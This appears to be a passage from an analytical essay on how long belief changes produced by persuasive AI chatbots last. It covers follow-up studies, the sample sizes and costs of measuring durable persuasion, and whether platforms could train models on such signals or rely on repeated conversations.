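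Shorter follow-ups can make persuasion look more durable than it is. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect after 14 days was almost exactly the same as on the first day, but the confidence interval for the change is wide enough to include a loss of up to half the effect. Two weeks is also much shorter than ten months, and a general habit of mind may last longer than an opinion about one policy. Earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion had stopped at one or two months.

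The older evidence on human persuasion is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which canvassers durably shifted political attitudes through long conversations. They also cite a study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck of 59 experiments on political ads, which found small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience. Because the ads had little effect to begin with, there was little that could last.

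Deep canvassing, which relies on getting people to talk, ranked low in the 2025 UK experiments, but those measured opinions just after the conversation. If its effects fade more slowly than those of a list of facts, the ranking could reverse within months. A reward based on immediate answers would then train a model to use the more durable method less. No published comparison of AI strategies has tested this over ten months.

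### Recording a belief that lasts

A click or purchase log provides almost no evidence of whether a belief lasted. To train for durable belief, a platform would need to know what people believed before they saw the message, to distinguish those it persuaded from those who already agreed. It would also need to assign messages at random, ask the same people again months later without reminding them of the message, and count those who didn't reply. A control group would need to answer the same questions, because asking people about something can change what they do.

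Later behaviour could replace some of the answers, but only where people make a new decision. The second £1 bonus in the donation experiment required a new decision, but continuing a monthly direct debit donation or an automatically renewing subscription doesn't. A platform would also have to record the other messages people saw in the meantime, or at least rely on random assignment to balance them across groups.

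This signal is expensive to measure because persuasive effects fade. Just after a conversation, detecting a 2.3-point difference between two versions of a chatbot takes about 1,200 people per version. If every effect shrinks to 14.7% of its original size, as the AI's did, that difference becomes 0.34 points. Detecting it takes about 55,000 people per version, or 81,000 if 69% of them answer the follow-up. At £2.80 per conversation, a laboratory would spend about £230,000 per version before paying anyone for the second survey. The number of people needed is probably higher, because people's initial opinions predict their answers less well after ten months than after ten minutes.

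Advertising platforms have trouble measuring lasting belief because the effects of ads are so small. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that a political ad moved votes in the field by about 0.015 percentage points. Detecting an effect that small with a yes/no question takes up to 180 million people per group, even before the effect fades. Knowing people's earlier answers would greatly reduce that number, but the platform would have to ask them. Even the largest platforms may therefore be unable to measure lasting belief well enough to train on it when people only glance at the messages.

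A company that runs a popular chatbot is in a better position. Its users already hold long conversations, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, so recruiting 81,000 users for each of several versions would be feasible. The company could ask users for an opinion at the start of a conversation and again months later, and link the two answers by account. This would be a laboratory study on a platform, with survey answers as the reward, so it supports the claim about platforms' scale but not the claim that clicks and purchases are better than surveys.

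### Repetition in place of durability

A platform may not need beliefs to last if it can renew them through repeated conversations. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months, which implies a half-life of about 3.6 months if it declined at a constant percentage rate. Suppose each new conversation restores the effect to 12.9 points without adding to it. Between conversations, the effect would fall to about 10.7 points for someone who talks with the AI every month and about 4.1 points for someone who does so every six months.

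But two measurements can't establish the shape of the decline. If the effect dropped to 4 points within two weeks and then levelled off, monthly conversations would leave people at around 4 points for half of each month. Repeated conversations might also become less persuasive as people tire of the arguments, or more persuasive if they come to trust the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

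*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with the same AI model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. After each one, they rated how much their opinion had changed and decided how they would split an imaginary €100 with a charity. Researchers can use these answers to see whether reported changes grow or shrink from week to week. But the dataset has no comparison group that had only one conversation. The AI was also instructed to point out fallacies in people's arguments rather than argue for a fixed position.

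Advertisers can often reach people just before they act, so the effect of a message doesn't need to last. An umbrella ad that appears as it starts to rain needs to influence someone for only a few minutes, and a political campaign can wait until the week of the election to advertise. Platforms can do this much better than laboratories, because they know what people are searching for and can reach them again at little cost. But a model trained on the results would learn which messages work at the moment of decision, and its training would not reward it for producing beliefs that last without reminders.

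Repetition also has drawbacks. Google found that people learn to ignore ads if they see too many poor ones, and users can abandon a chatbot that keeps arguing with them. Of the 2,644 people who registered for the Italian study, only 814 completed all four conversations.
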